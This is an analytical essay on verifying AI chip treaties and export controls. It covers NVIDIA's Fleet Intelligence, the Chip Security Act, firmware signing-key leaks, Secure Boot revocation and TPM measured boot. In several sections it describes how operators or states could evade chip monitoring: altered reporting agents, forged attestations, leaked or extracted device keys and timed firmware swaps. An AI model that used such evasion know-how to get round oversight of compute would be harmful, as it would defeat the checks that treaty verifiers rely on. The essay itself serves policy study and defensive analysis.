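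NVIDIA has since made the tool harder to decline. It made Fleet Intelligence generally available to customers in May 2026, free of charge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in November NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies in the region to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

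NVIDIA said the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis started with in 2024. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that this figure measures how widely operators use the tool, not how well it detects diversion. NVIDIA gave no date for the requirement and did not explain how audits would check a GPU's location. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that NVIDIA disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

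The evidence is also weaker for older GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the last two. For a Hopper GPU, the auditor has to trust what the agent reports. The agent's source code is public, so an operator can check that it collects only what NVIDIA claims, but could also easily write an altered agent that reports GPUs the operator has already sold. With attestation, the altered agent would need a signature from the sold GPU.

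A smuggled GPU will normally not run the agent, so the auditor has to notice that its report is missing. That requires a complete list of the GPUs that should be reporting. NVIDIA knows which GPUs it sold and at least who first bought them. A treaty verifier would need to get the same list from the manufacturer or build its own by counting GPUs on site.

A GPU's location also does not show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent GPUs in other countries over the internet, and the Commerce Department issued rules against this in November 2026. Verifying an AI treaty would also require knowing how much computation the GPUs perform and whether they are training a large model. Fleet Intelligence already collects some relevant data, such as power use, GPU utilisation, memory traffic and traffic between GPUs.

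In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares three designs for counting a chip's computations and judges the reuse of existing counters the weakest against an adversary. The H100 has counters for operations and data traffic, but they are read through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging, not to withstand a deceptive operator. An attestation report can show that a GPU runs approved firmware, but not that the operator's server left the counter readings unchanged. To show that, the GPU would have to sign the readings too, and the verifier would have to trust the firmware that reads them.

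### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks by law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both houses still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

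Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, is the most detailed public version of the bill after the committee's. Eastland's sources said the bill changed very little in the final negotiations, but the wording could still differ from what follows.

The amendment gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go to other countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It can take several forms:

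- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by a reliable company, usually American, that it controls the chips and can account for all of them
- location checks through a trusted landmark server

The statements in the second item are legal declarations by a company. The bill also calls these "attestations", but they involve no device key or measurements, so the department could meet the requirement without using the GPUs' attestation. It could also choose different mechanisms for different countries.

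The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (software that stops a chip outside a permitted area) or any physical change to the chip for location checks, but it does not forbid them either. It leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. An assessment of possible improvements to the mechanisms is due two years after enactment, and the department may then require them within two more years.

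Several parts of the bill have become weaker since 2025. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the first deadline moved from 180 days in the original bill to one year in the version the committee approved in March. The committee's version also required the department to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, but under Huizenga's June text the rules only "may include" such a duty. The department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have to. Rehman argues that it should, because the records could be very useful for verifying a treaty later. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator who knows the date could return moved chips before the inspection.

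The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would also need ten more full-time employees to run the system, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

There is less dispute than before about whether the toughest option is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it. Two weeks later NVIDIA decided to make its own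 tool compulsory for some customers, which supports his account.

The most important limit for a treaty is that the June text exempts chips inside the United States. The Commerce Department can use the mechanism to monitor American chips abroad, but other countries cannot use it to monitor those in the United States. This makes sense for export control, where the United States is the verifier and can rely on NVIDIA's certificates because the company answers to American law. A reciprocal AI agreement would have to cover American data centres, where the United States is both the vendor's home state and the host.

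### China's objection to the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a Hopper GPU with reduced performance, to comply with limits on exports to China. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, meaning hidden ways for someone other than the owner to access or control it. The regulator published no technical evidence of backdoors. Transformer linked the regulator's concern to the American proposals for tracking chips.

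NVIDIA denied the allegation and published a statement that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that building them in would be a mistake. Transformer notes that location checks based on delay need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The checks only work if the GPU answers a request, and the operator can prevent that by not installing the software or by cutting the GPU off from the internet.

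Later proposals by American politicians make China's worry easier to understand. Infobae reported in November 2026 that Foster plans a stricter bill, under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could operate. A GPU built to comply with such a law would stop working whenever the American authorities withheld its licence. Foster's plan shows that the US government may one day order NVIDIA to add such a feature, though it is not evidence that the H20 had one in 2025.

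Even if NVIDIA's denial is entirely true, it covers only the chips and firmware that existed when the company made it. NVIDIA can sign new firmware at any time, and a GPU will accept it if the operator installs it. A Chinese operator could refuse every update, but its GPUs would then keep their known security flaws.

### Evidence that could settle it

China could prove a backdoor in the H20 with a single working demonstration. It is well placed to search for a backdoor because it has the chips, the laboratories and full control over the networks the chips run on. Its engineers could record everything a GPU sends and receives, or show that a certain input makes it stop. If they found nothing, the regulator would still have no proof that the H20 is safe, because a backdoor might respond only to a secret input that nobody tried.

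Some tests would rule out particular designs. If H20s run for a year on a network with no outside connection, they evidently do not need a licence renewed more often than that. Isolation also protects against a kill switch that waits for a command from abroad, unless someone hides the command in data the operator brings in, such as an AI model or a software update. It stops a GPU from sending data out too, but the operator then cannot rent the GPU out over the internet.

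Published firmware would go further, because Chinese engineers could read the code for commands that shut down a GPU or copy its memory, and use the hash to check that their own GPUs run it. They could repeat this for every update, so trust in NVIDIA's denial would no longer depend only on its future conduct. If NVIDIA wanted to protect trade secrets, it could instead let foreign experts read the source code on its premises, watch it being compiled, and leave with only the resulting hash. NVIDIA would have to agree to a reproducible build, and the experts would need enough time to understand a very large program.

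Neither method covers the circuits or the GPU's first code. Unlike Caliptra, the H20 has no published design that a laboratory could compare with an opened chip. Fully answering the regulator's question would therefore require NVIDIA to disclose far more than chip companies normally do.

Chinese inspectors could act as a second endorser by visiting American data centres and registering the public keys of the GPUs there. NVIDIA could then no longer pass off nonexistent GPUs as real, though it could still forge reports with any device keys it had copied. The register would not show whether a genuine GPU contains a backdoor, so it would not have helped with the H20.

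GPUs sold in China could also require a firmware signature from a Chinese body, which would address the fear of a special version for China more directly. The United States would probably object, because that body could block an update that enforces export controls. The Chinese body would also need the source code to judge what it was signing.

China can also avoid American GPUs by buying from Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips. The United States would not be the vendor state for those chips, but an American verifier would then face the reverse problem, because the company vouching for the chips' reports would answer to Chinese law.

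## When firmware signing keys leak or expire

A company that signs firmware honestly can still lose control of its signing key or let it expire. The consequences are clearest in personal computers and servers, because Windows machines have had secure boot since 2012.

A PC with an Intel processor can check its software in two steps, with separate keys. In the first step, Intel Boot Guard, a small module signed by Intel runs before the computer's firmware and checks that firmware with the device maker's key. The second step is UEFI Secure Boot, named after the industry standard for PC firmware. The firmware checks every program that runs before the operating system against a list of keys and hashes it may accept and a revocation list of those it must refuse.

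Changing either list requires a signature from the right key. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys. The device maker typically holds the top one, the Platform Key. The keys below it sign changes to the lists, and on Windows machines Microsoft holds one of them.

### MSI's keys for Intel Boot Guard

In March 2023 the extortion group Money Message claimed to have stolen 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. According to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, the group demanded $4 million and later began publishing the data.

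Binarly, a firmware security company, searched the leaked MSI files and found private signing keys. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (Binarly, 2023) lists 57 products affected by the keys that sign firmware images and 166 affected by the Boot Guard keys. Press reports from May 2023 gave 116 for the Boot Guard keys, and Binarly (2025) gives only "more than 100". These are numbers of models, and nobody has published how many machines MSI sold.

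Anyone with the Boot Guard keys could sign altered firmware that the affected machines would accept as MSI's own. Binarly examined the firmware files on MSI's website and concluded that the attackers had not inserted malicious code. That search covered only the files MSI distributed, so it could not rule out that someone would later sign a special version for a single machine.

Binarly found that the MSI leak might also have made Boot Guard ineffective on some devices from other companies, including Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. It had also found a key from a September 2022 leak on both Intel and Supermicro devices, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for device makers. Intel said in May 2023 that it was investigating, and referred to the keys as MSI's in a statement printed in ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM private key allegedly leaked* (2023). A treaty verifier who relies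 on two companies having independent signing keys would need to check that they do.

Nobody could repair the machines MSI had already sold. The processor recognizes the device maker's key by a hash in the chipset's fuses, and *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives this as the reason devices remain vulnerable to a leak from years ago. The fuses prevent both attackers and MSI from replacing the key. MSI can use a new key for future models, but the old ones would reject firmware signed with it and go on accepting the leaked key. Rollback protection doesn't help, because a thief can put any version number on a file before signing it.

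Chip designers can prepare for a leak by providing spare keys, as Caliptra's designers did. But someone has to revoke the leaked key on every chip, and a host state that has obtained the key has a strong incentive not to. The verifier would have to check that the key had been revoked on each chip.

A leaked signing key lets the host state make a chip with secure boot run the host's own code, which it normally can't do. A measurement record wouldn't stop that code from running, but it could reveal it if the thief doesn't control whatever makes the first entry. If the Intel-signed module hashes the device maker's firmware before starting it, a remote verifier will see a hash that matches none of MSI's releases. If the firmware hashes itself, an altered version can record the genuine hash instead. Kicksecure's *Verified Boot*, a community guide, also describes this weakness.

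Firmware signing keys have continued to leak. Matrosov and Pagani report that in March 2025 a researcher alerted Binarly to Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package from the laptop manufacturer Clevo.

### A test key in almost 900 products

In July 2024 Binarly disclosed that many device makers had shipped computers with a Platform Key meant only for testing, a problem it named PKfail. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many of them, had included the key in its sample code, with a certificate containing the words "DO NOT TRUST", and expected each maker to replace it.

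Binarly's *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine secure boot on UEFI ecosystem* reports almost 900 affected device models and 22 different test keys. The oldest affected firmware dates from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Matrosov and Pagani found test keys in about a tenth of a collection of 80,000 firmware images from all the major makers.

In January 2023, somebody publicly posted source code on GitHub that included the private half of one of these keys, in a file with a four-character password. The code stayed there until June. With that key, an attacker who already had access to an affected machine could change its lists and make it accept any start-up program.

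CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains why nothing caught the mistake. (CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the repair of software flaws.) The firmware only checks whether a key is in its own database. The standard did not require it to reject a key whose certificate contained a warning, and no automatic check stopped makers from shipping such a key.

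The Platform Key is in rewritable memory, so a firmware update can replace it, but normally only the device maker provides such updates. CERT/CC contacted 15 companies, most of them between May and August 2024. Supermicro said in July that its latest firmware no longer had the problem. Intel said it no longer supported the affected products. AMI said it supplies test keys for development, not production. Ten of the 15 have no statement on CERT/CC's page. Microsoft and its partners released a tool that lets owners replace the key without waiting for the device maker.

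By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware that year. *PKfail* (2024) puts the first warning to CERT/CC at 17 April 2024, so the industry took about a year to clean up new firmware after shipping the fault for 12 years. Machines already in use keep the test key if their owners never install the update or if the maker has stopped supporting the product.

A remote verifier could easily have missed PKfail, even with a complete measurement record. The test key was part of the genuine firmware, so the hash of an affected machine's firmware would have matched the maker's own reference value. If the record included the Platform Key, it would have shown that unrelated companies were using the same one, but CERT/CC notes that many PCs' key databases can't be checked remotely. If an attacker had used the leaked key to start a hostile program, genuine firmware would have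 recorded that program's hash before running it, so the verifier could have noticed the unfamiliar entry afterwards.

The firmware files were available for download throughout those 12 years, and the warning was in plain text. A treaty that relies on published firmware would therefore need to name and pay people to examine that firmware, including its keys and settings.

AMD made a similar mistake with its processors. According to Matrosov and Pagani, Google researchers found that AMD had protected updates to the processors' microcode, which controls their most basic operations, with an example key from a NIST publication. AMD used the key from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. Altered microcode can change what any instruction does, including the instructions that calculate a measurement.

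### Flawed firmware with a valid signature

A signature remains valid even if the signing authority later learns that the program has a serious flaw. The revocation list therefore has to include individual programs as well as stolen keys.

Rollback protection solves this problem when one company numbers all the versions of one program. But under UEFI Secure Boot, Microsoft signs start-up programs for many other companies, and most PCs accept all of them. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining secure boot* identifies 11 old programs of this kind. They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools and exam software that Microsoft had signed for Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. A computer accepted them whether or not its owner had used the products they belonged to. CERT/CC explains that they stayed trusted because nobody had put them on the revocation list. ESET reported them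 on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, almost four months later.

Storage is one limit on revocation, since PCs typically have 32 kilobytes for the revocation list. In 2020, a single flaw in a boot program common on Linux machines added 150 hashes and three certificates to the list, using about 10 kilobytes. The response, according to ESET, was to store minimum version numbers for the most common boot programs, so that one number excludes every older build. However, programs written before that change don't check the number.

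A revocation also has to reach every machine. In July 2024 Microsoft revoked several flawed programs, but the UEFI Forum, an industry body, did not add them to the revocation list that other suppliers used. Matrosov and Pagani estimate that machines relying on the Forum's list went without the revocation for about six months, although the flaw was public. A treaty with several bodies publishing revocation lists would have the same problem.

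The greatest obstacle is that revoking a program can stop legitimate machines from starting. In 2023 Microsoft had to respond to BlackLotus, malware that used old, validly signed versions of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes the stages of the response. Microsoft released the first protections in May 2023 and initially tried to block the flawed versions one by one. In April 2024 it switched to revoking the certificate behind all the old boot managers, which is more reliable but blocks old recovery disks. Some HP computers needed new firmware first, and certain VMware virtual machines failed to start afterwards. An owner cannot undo the change while Secure Boot stays on.

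For these reasons Microsoft left the revocation optional and promised at least six months' notice before making it compulsory. In July 2026, more than three years after the first protections, ESET still described compulsory revocation as coming "soon".

Measured boot would have helped a remote verifier here, because the old boot manager and the repaired one have different hashes, though the machine would still have started the flawed program. A record of signers alone would not have distinguished the two, since Microsoft signed both.

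### Microsoft's certificates from 2011

The certificates for Microsoft's original Secure Boot keys all expired in 2026. More than 1 billion devices depend on these certificates, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft prepares to refresh Secure Boot's digital certificate* (2026).

| Certificate from 2011 | Expired in 2026 | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the two lists |
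| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Start-up programs from other companies |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The program that starts Windows |

The machines kept working. ESET explains that the expiry date does not affect the check, so a PC that holds the old certificate keeps accepting everything signed with it unless somebody revokes it. However, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that a machine without the new certificates will no longer receive revocations or fixes for its start-up software. That machine slowly becomes easier to attack, and its owner may not notice.

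Microsoft could not replace the certificates alone. Adding a new key that can change the lists requires the Platform Key, which the device maker holds, and some machines also need a firmware update before they can store the new certificates correctly. Makers may offer such updates only while they support a product. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) reports that versions of Windows that no longer get updates are also excluded, unless the owner has joined Microsoft's extended support programme.

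The replacement certificates date from 2023 but were still being rolled out three years later. Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* (2026) reports that an update on 8 September 2026 increased the number of machines that could receive them automatically. Microsoft has not published how many machines lack them. This change was planned, and its date was known 15 years ahead. A treaty body replacing keys on chips in several countries after an unexpected leak could not count on being faster.

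With a measurement record that included the two lists, a verifier could have identified the machines that still lacked the new certificates. Installing them could still cause trouble, because it changes the measurements. Windows can lock a disk's encryption key to particular measurements, much as a TPM can hold a sealed secret for a chip with Caliptra. Microsoft warns that some machines may require a recovery key after the BlackLotus changes, and it blocked some of those changes on certain older servers because of problems with TPM measurements. A verifier would likewise need the new reference values before the chips are updated, or thousands of compliant machines would appear to be in violation on the same day.

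The parties to a treaty also have to decide whether chips should enforce a certificate's expiry date. If chips ignore it, as PCs do, old approvals last until somebody revokes them. If chips enforce it, whoever issues the next certificate can shut the chips down by withholding it, as with flexHEG's licences.

### A signature ordered by law

The MSI leak became public because the thieves released what they had stolen, and Binarly could confirm the danger of the AMI key because a copy had turned up on a public website. When a vendor state orders a company to sign special firmware, there is no leaked key to find. Keeping the private key in tamper-resistant hardware, as Binarly advises device makers to do, doesn't prevent this, because the company can sign the firmware without the key ever leaving its control. The chip then starts the firmware because the signature is valid.

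Replacing the key or revoking the special version would also fail. The government could order the company to sign with the new key, and revocation depends on the same company that signed the special version. On PCs, Microsoft both signs other companies' start-up programs and manages the revocation list, so a single order could cover both signing and revocation.

A chip that also requires signatures from other parties could reject the special version. On chips with a single signing authority, the remaining protection is to compare attestation reports with published builds. That comparison has to cover every monitored chip, because a government may want its version on only a few machines, perhaps in one building.

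Attestation also has to be frequent. If someone installs the special version on Monday and restores the ordinary one on Friday, restarting each time, an attestation report on Saturday will contain only ordinary measurements. A treaty could require a report after every start. The Trusted Computing Group's specification makes this enforceable, because a TPM includes a count of its restarts in the statements it signs. If the count rises by two and the verifier has received only one report, one start went unreported. The host could claim that the network had failed, so the treaty would also have to specify what happens after an unexplained gap.

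A government could also order the vendor to revoke firmware that the treaty parties had approved, and every chip that installed the new revocation list would then refuse to start that firmware. The host state could protect itself by rejecting new lists, but its chips would then keep accepting firmware with known flaws. Treaty parties would therefore need a say in revocations as well as updates.

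## Measured boot on computers that the host controls

Attestation reports can expose a special version of firmware only if the reports are accurate. On PCs and servers, they usually come from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that stores measurements in its registers. Owners mostly use TPMs to protect their machines against malware and thieves. Under a treaty, however, the verifier suspects the owner. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a similar problem with companies that report what their own AI agents have done, since in a self-report "the witness is also the suspect". The TPM should supply evidence that the owner cannot rewrite.

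### Registers, log and keys

A TPM can be a separate chip on the circuit board, a program in a protected part of the main processor, or a circuit inside the processor. It cannot read the computer's memory or detect which programs start. Software on the main processor hashes the next component to start and sends the hash to the TPM, which extends one of its 24 registers with it. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to widely used open-source PC firmware, therefore treats the TPM as the root of trust for storing and reporting measurements, and the computer's firmware as the root of trust for making them.

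By convention, registers 0 to 7 belong to the platform and registers 8 to 15 to the operating system. Measurements of different kinds of software go into different registers, so a verifier can see which part of a machine has changed.

| Register | What software records there |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The firmware and its settings |
| 4 | The bootloader |
| 7 | Whether secure boot is on, and which keys it accepts or refuses |
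| 10 | Files and programs that Linux measures while it runs |
| 12 | The kernel's start-up options, on some Linux systems |
| 15 | The key to the encrypted disk, if the owner turns this on |

The verifier replays the event log against the registers. The log also describes each measurement. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the verifier needs reference information to interpret the entries.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that a TPM has an endorsement key, which identifies it and which the manufacturer can certify, and a separate attestation key, which signs its reports. The verifier uses the endorsement key to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, but this doesn't show which computer the TPM is in. *PRA-TLS* includes a check against evidence relayed from another machine, and treaty inspectors would likewise have to confirm that each TPM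 is in the server registered under its key.

The method also applies to devices other than PCs and servers. *RFC 9683*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, sets out a procedure for remotely checking the firmware and software of network devices that contain TPMs. The same procedure could cover the switches that connect AI chips.

### Genuine, complete and accurate

A verifier needs to know whether an event log is genuine, complete and accurate. The log is genuine if nobody altered it after the measurements, complete if every component that ran has an entry, and accurate if the component in each entry is the one that then ran.

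| What happens | Log | Does the log match the registers? | Is the record right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage measures the next and starts it | B, K, D | Yes | Yes |
| The owner later deletes the driver's entry | B, K | No | No, altered |
| The kernel loads the driver without measuring it | B, K | Yes | No, incomplete |
| The bootloader measures K but starts a different kernel | B, K, D | Yes | No, inaccurate |

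Replaying the log reveals only the deleted entry. In the last two cases, the TPM signs its registers correctly and the log matches them, but the record is still wrong.

The replay can also fail on a machine that has not been tampered with. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, a blog post by mjg59, describes a machine where replaying the log did not produce the value in register 7. The log contained an unexpected entry about Intel Boot Guard. Register 7 holds the secure boot settings, so a remote verifier could not have told whether secure boot was on, even though there was no sign of an attack.

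No cryptographic test can show that the measurements are complete, because the registers contain only what software sent to them. The verifier must learn from another source which measurements an honest machine makes.

### What TPMSpy recorded

In a study published in September 2026, Lacko and Švenda of Masaryk University in Brno described TPMSpy, which they built to obtain a list of measurements that does not depend on the log. They chose to use a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running as a program on a real one. Probes on a computer's wiring need physical access and are hard to use on a large scale, and tracing tools inside the operating system miss everything that happens before the kernel starts.

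1. The virtual machine started, with a software TPM in place of a chip.
2. TPMSpy acted as a relay on the channel between the two. It copied every command and reply and passed them on.
3. A script then collected the virtual machine's event log.
4. Other scripts compared the log with the copied commands, and compared repeated starts of the same version with each other.

Lacko and Švenda also compared the measurements with the published documentation of systemd, the program that starts services on most major Linux distributions. They tested versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, and started each version 1,000 times on NixOS, a distribution that makes it easy to rebuild old software exactly. For newer features they used Fedora and Ubuntu. The relay did not measurably slow startup. Ten starts of Fedora 43 averaged about 22.1 seconds with the relay and 23.8 seconds without it, a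 difference within normal variation.

For the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel, the copied commands matched the event log. The problems were elsewhere:

- **Undocumented measurements.** The bootloader in version 245 recorded the kernel's start-up options in register 8, but the documentation did not mention this until version 248. Developers had added the feature in 2016 without announcing it. A verifier would have seen a value in register 8 and had to investigate where it came from.
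- **A change of register.** Version 251 moved this measurement to register 12, to avoid a conflict with another bootloader. The documentation covered the move, but a verifier with the old reference values would have found both registers wrong.
- **Missing measurements.** On Fedora 43 with version 258, in a set-up that bundles the kernel with its options in one file, the expected entry in register 12 was absent. Register 15 also lacked measurements that the documentation had led Lacko and Švenda to expect.
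- **Separate logs.** The services that start after the kernel did not write their measurements in the main event log. From version 255 they used a file of their own, and before that only the system's general journal. The Linux component that measures programs while the system runs, called IMA, used yet another file, because it can make hundreds of entries and the memory for the main log is limited.

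A verifier that replays only the main log will therefore get the wrong values for registers 10, 11 and 15 on many of these systems. It can reject a machine that may be honest, or it can ignore those registers and leave whatever software records in them unchecked. Lacko and Švenda state in their summary that the inconsistencies prevent reliable attestation and disk decryption. Their detailed results support a narrower conclusion about attestation, because a verifier that knows where all the logs are can request them and replay the entries together. This is still difficult when the log locations change between versions.

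These failures happened by accident, because developers changed their software without always updating the documentation. The project is open source and documents its use of the TPM better than most. Windows 11 also showed a distinct pattern of measurements in registers 11 to 14, but Microsoft's documentation was not specific enough to test the pattern against.

The study provides little evidence about how physical machines behave. Lacko and Švenda did not examine how software TPMs differ from real ones. They had no precise documentation to check the firmware's registers against, so they could only compare the registers between runs. The firmware in a virtual machine is also not the firmware that server makers ship. TPMSpy can detect that a measurement is missing from the log, but it cannot detect that the system failed to measure a component, because an unmeasured component produces no command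 for TPMSpy to copy.

The study also assumes that the computer running the virtual machine is trustworthy. Under a treaty, that computer would belong to the host, and a host that runs both the virtual machine and the software TPM can make that TPM report anything. A verifier should therefore accept only attestation keys that belong to a physical TPM. Sokolov's experiment also used a software TPM, and he says the experiment proves nothing about real hardware.

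Treaty parties could still use the method before deployment. They could run the agreed software in a laboratory with a relay of this kind, list every measurement the software makes and where it logs each one, and use the list as the reference values.

Such a list is easier to make for start-up than for a system that has been running for months. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, ran experiments with IMA and Keylime, an open-source tool that collects signed measurements from many servers. He wrote to Linux developers in February 2025 that IMA "may not reflect the whole picture" of which programs had run, and that changes outside the kernel might not be enough to fix this. Sasaki and colleagues cite a study by Ruffin and others, who found five flaws that let an attacker run software without such a system detecting it. These flaws are more serious for a treaty than the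 accidents in systemd, because a hostile owner could look for them.

### False alarms after routine updates

Routine updates can make uncompromised machines fail attestation. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (Ozga, Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) explains that security patches change the measurements of the files they replace, and monitoring systems report these changes as violations. Suppliers may release patches often and machines may install them automatically, so the verifier can receive new measurements before it has reference values for them. According to Sasaki and colleagues, Ruffin's team confirmed this in experiments with Keylime, where unexpected operating system updates caused uncompromised machines to fail. Automatically generated lists of accepted measurements reduce the problem, but the checks still need continuous online monitoring, which a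 state may not want in its data centres.

Ozga and colleagues proposed that updates carry digital signatures for the files they change, so that a monitoring system can recognise the changes as legitimate. With this method, 99.76 per cent of packages in the main and community collections of Alpine, a Linux distribution, could be installed safely. This figure does not measure how many false alarms a data centre would produce.

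The rate of false alarms matters because inspectors can investigate only a limited number of alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 servers each send one report a month, that 1 per cent of the reports fail for innocent reasons, and that one server is running forbidden firmware. The verifier receives about 101 alarms. If its inspectors can investigate ten of them, chosen at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding the forbidden firmware that month and a 71 per cent chance within a year. If only 0.1 per cent of reports fail for innocent reasons, there are about 11 alarms, and the chance of finding it in the first month is 91 per cent.

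Innocent alarms will probably come in clusters, because servers in a data centre often run the same software. An update tends to produce the same unfamiliar hash on thousands of machines at once, and one explanation covers them all. A hash that appears on only one server deserves more attention. A host that wants to hide something could therefore keep its servers slightly different from one another, with the plausible excuse that operators also do this for ordinary reasons. A treaty could forbid such variation on monitored machines and limit them to a short list of programs.

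Ozga and colleagues' remedy would also weaken measured boot as a check on the signing authority, because a verifier that accepts any validly signed file would accept an update that a government has ordered. Publishing the hash of each update before installation avoids this, especially with reproducible builds, but it delays urgent repairs.

### Who vouches for the first measurement

Each entry in a measurement record is reliable only if the boot stage that wrote it recorded the measurement correctly, so anyone who can alter the first code that runs can falsify the whole record.

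One way to protect the first measurement is to make the code that takes it impossible to change. *BootKeeper* (Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Trusted Computing Group's specification for PCs requires this code to be immutable, but defines "immutable" to mean that only an approved agent can change it, by an approved method. Most firmware met the requirement through signed updates. On those machines, measured boot did not protect against misuse of the vendor's signing key, because whoever held the key could replace the code. Some vendors also failed to measure the first code at all, and some older machines accepted unsigned updates.

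Newer machines with Intel Boot Guard or HP's equivalent protect the first code that runs in hardware, so the host can no longer replace it with an update. The host also cannot inspect this code as it would a file. The verifier has to trust the company that made the processor.

Chevalier and colleagues developed a way to check the measuring code in older firmware before anyone installs it. Their program analyses the firmware file and tests three things:

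- The first code measures every part of the firmware that can run.
- It uses a correct hash function.
- Nothing alters a hash between its calculation and its delivery to the TPM.

They tested the program on several open-source firmware images and on attacks they designed themselves. Because it analyses the binary, engineers could in principle use it without the source code, for example on firmware from a foreign vendor. But it examines a file, so treaty parties would still need evidence that the chip contains the same code. It also does not cover first code in protected hardware, and the analysis assumes an attacker without physical access.

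Hardware attestation therefore shifts trust to the manufacturer instead of removing the need for it, as Sokolov acknowledges. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of such systems stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together. They could add a fake secure device to a network, possibly without anyone noticing, though this would not necessarily let them read data on a genuine device already running.

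On a server with a TPM, several companies may share the powers that NVIDIA has over its GPUs. One company can make the TPM and certify its key, another can make the processor and the first code it runs, and a third can write the firmware. The TPM maker can deceive the verifier alone by certifying a false key, and the processor maker can do so through the first code, so this division does not protect the verifier as k-of-n approval would. If the three companies answer to different governments, each government has its own way to interfere.

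A treaty could require each server to have two TPMs from rival countries and accept a report only if both had signed it, much as Simmons proposed for seismic stations. That would protect against a false certificate from one TPM maker, but both TPMs would still receive their measurements from the same first code.

### Physical access and lost device keys

The host has physical access to the machine, so it can also attack the TPM or the processor directly. Researchers with such access have reset TPMs, as Lacko and Švenda mention, and a reset undermines the record because it clears the registers. In 2025, researchers extracted keys used for attestation from current confidential-computing processors.

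SecurityWeek reports that the 2025 TEE.fail attack works against the latest confidential-computing products from both Intel and AMD. The researchers say that it also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's processor. A treaty that depended on reports from GPUs might therefore have to protect the whole server. Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the device keys on Milan, an older generation of AMD's EPYC server processors.

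A report signed with an extracted key is indistinguishable from one that the chip signed. The manufacturer's certificate is still valid, and a treaty register of device keys doesn't help, because it lists the same key. The host could use the chip for anything while another computer sent reports of an idle machine running approved firmware.

How much a host can cheat depends on how hard it is to extract each key. If every chip has its own key, a host that wants to hide a training run on 10,000 chips needs to extract up to 10,000 keys. This is slow and conspicuous if the attack requires laboratory work on each machine, but a software attack would be much easier to repeat.

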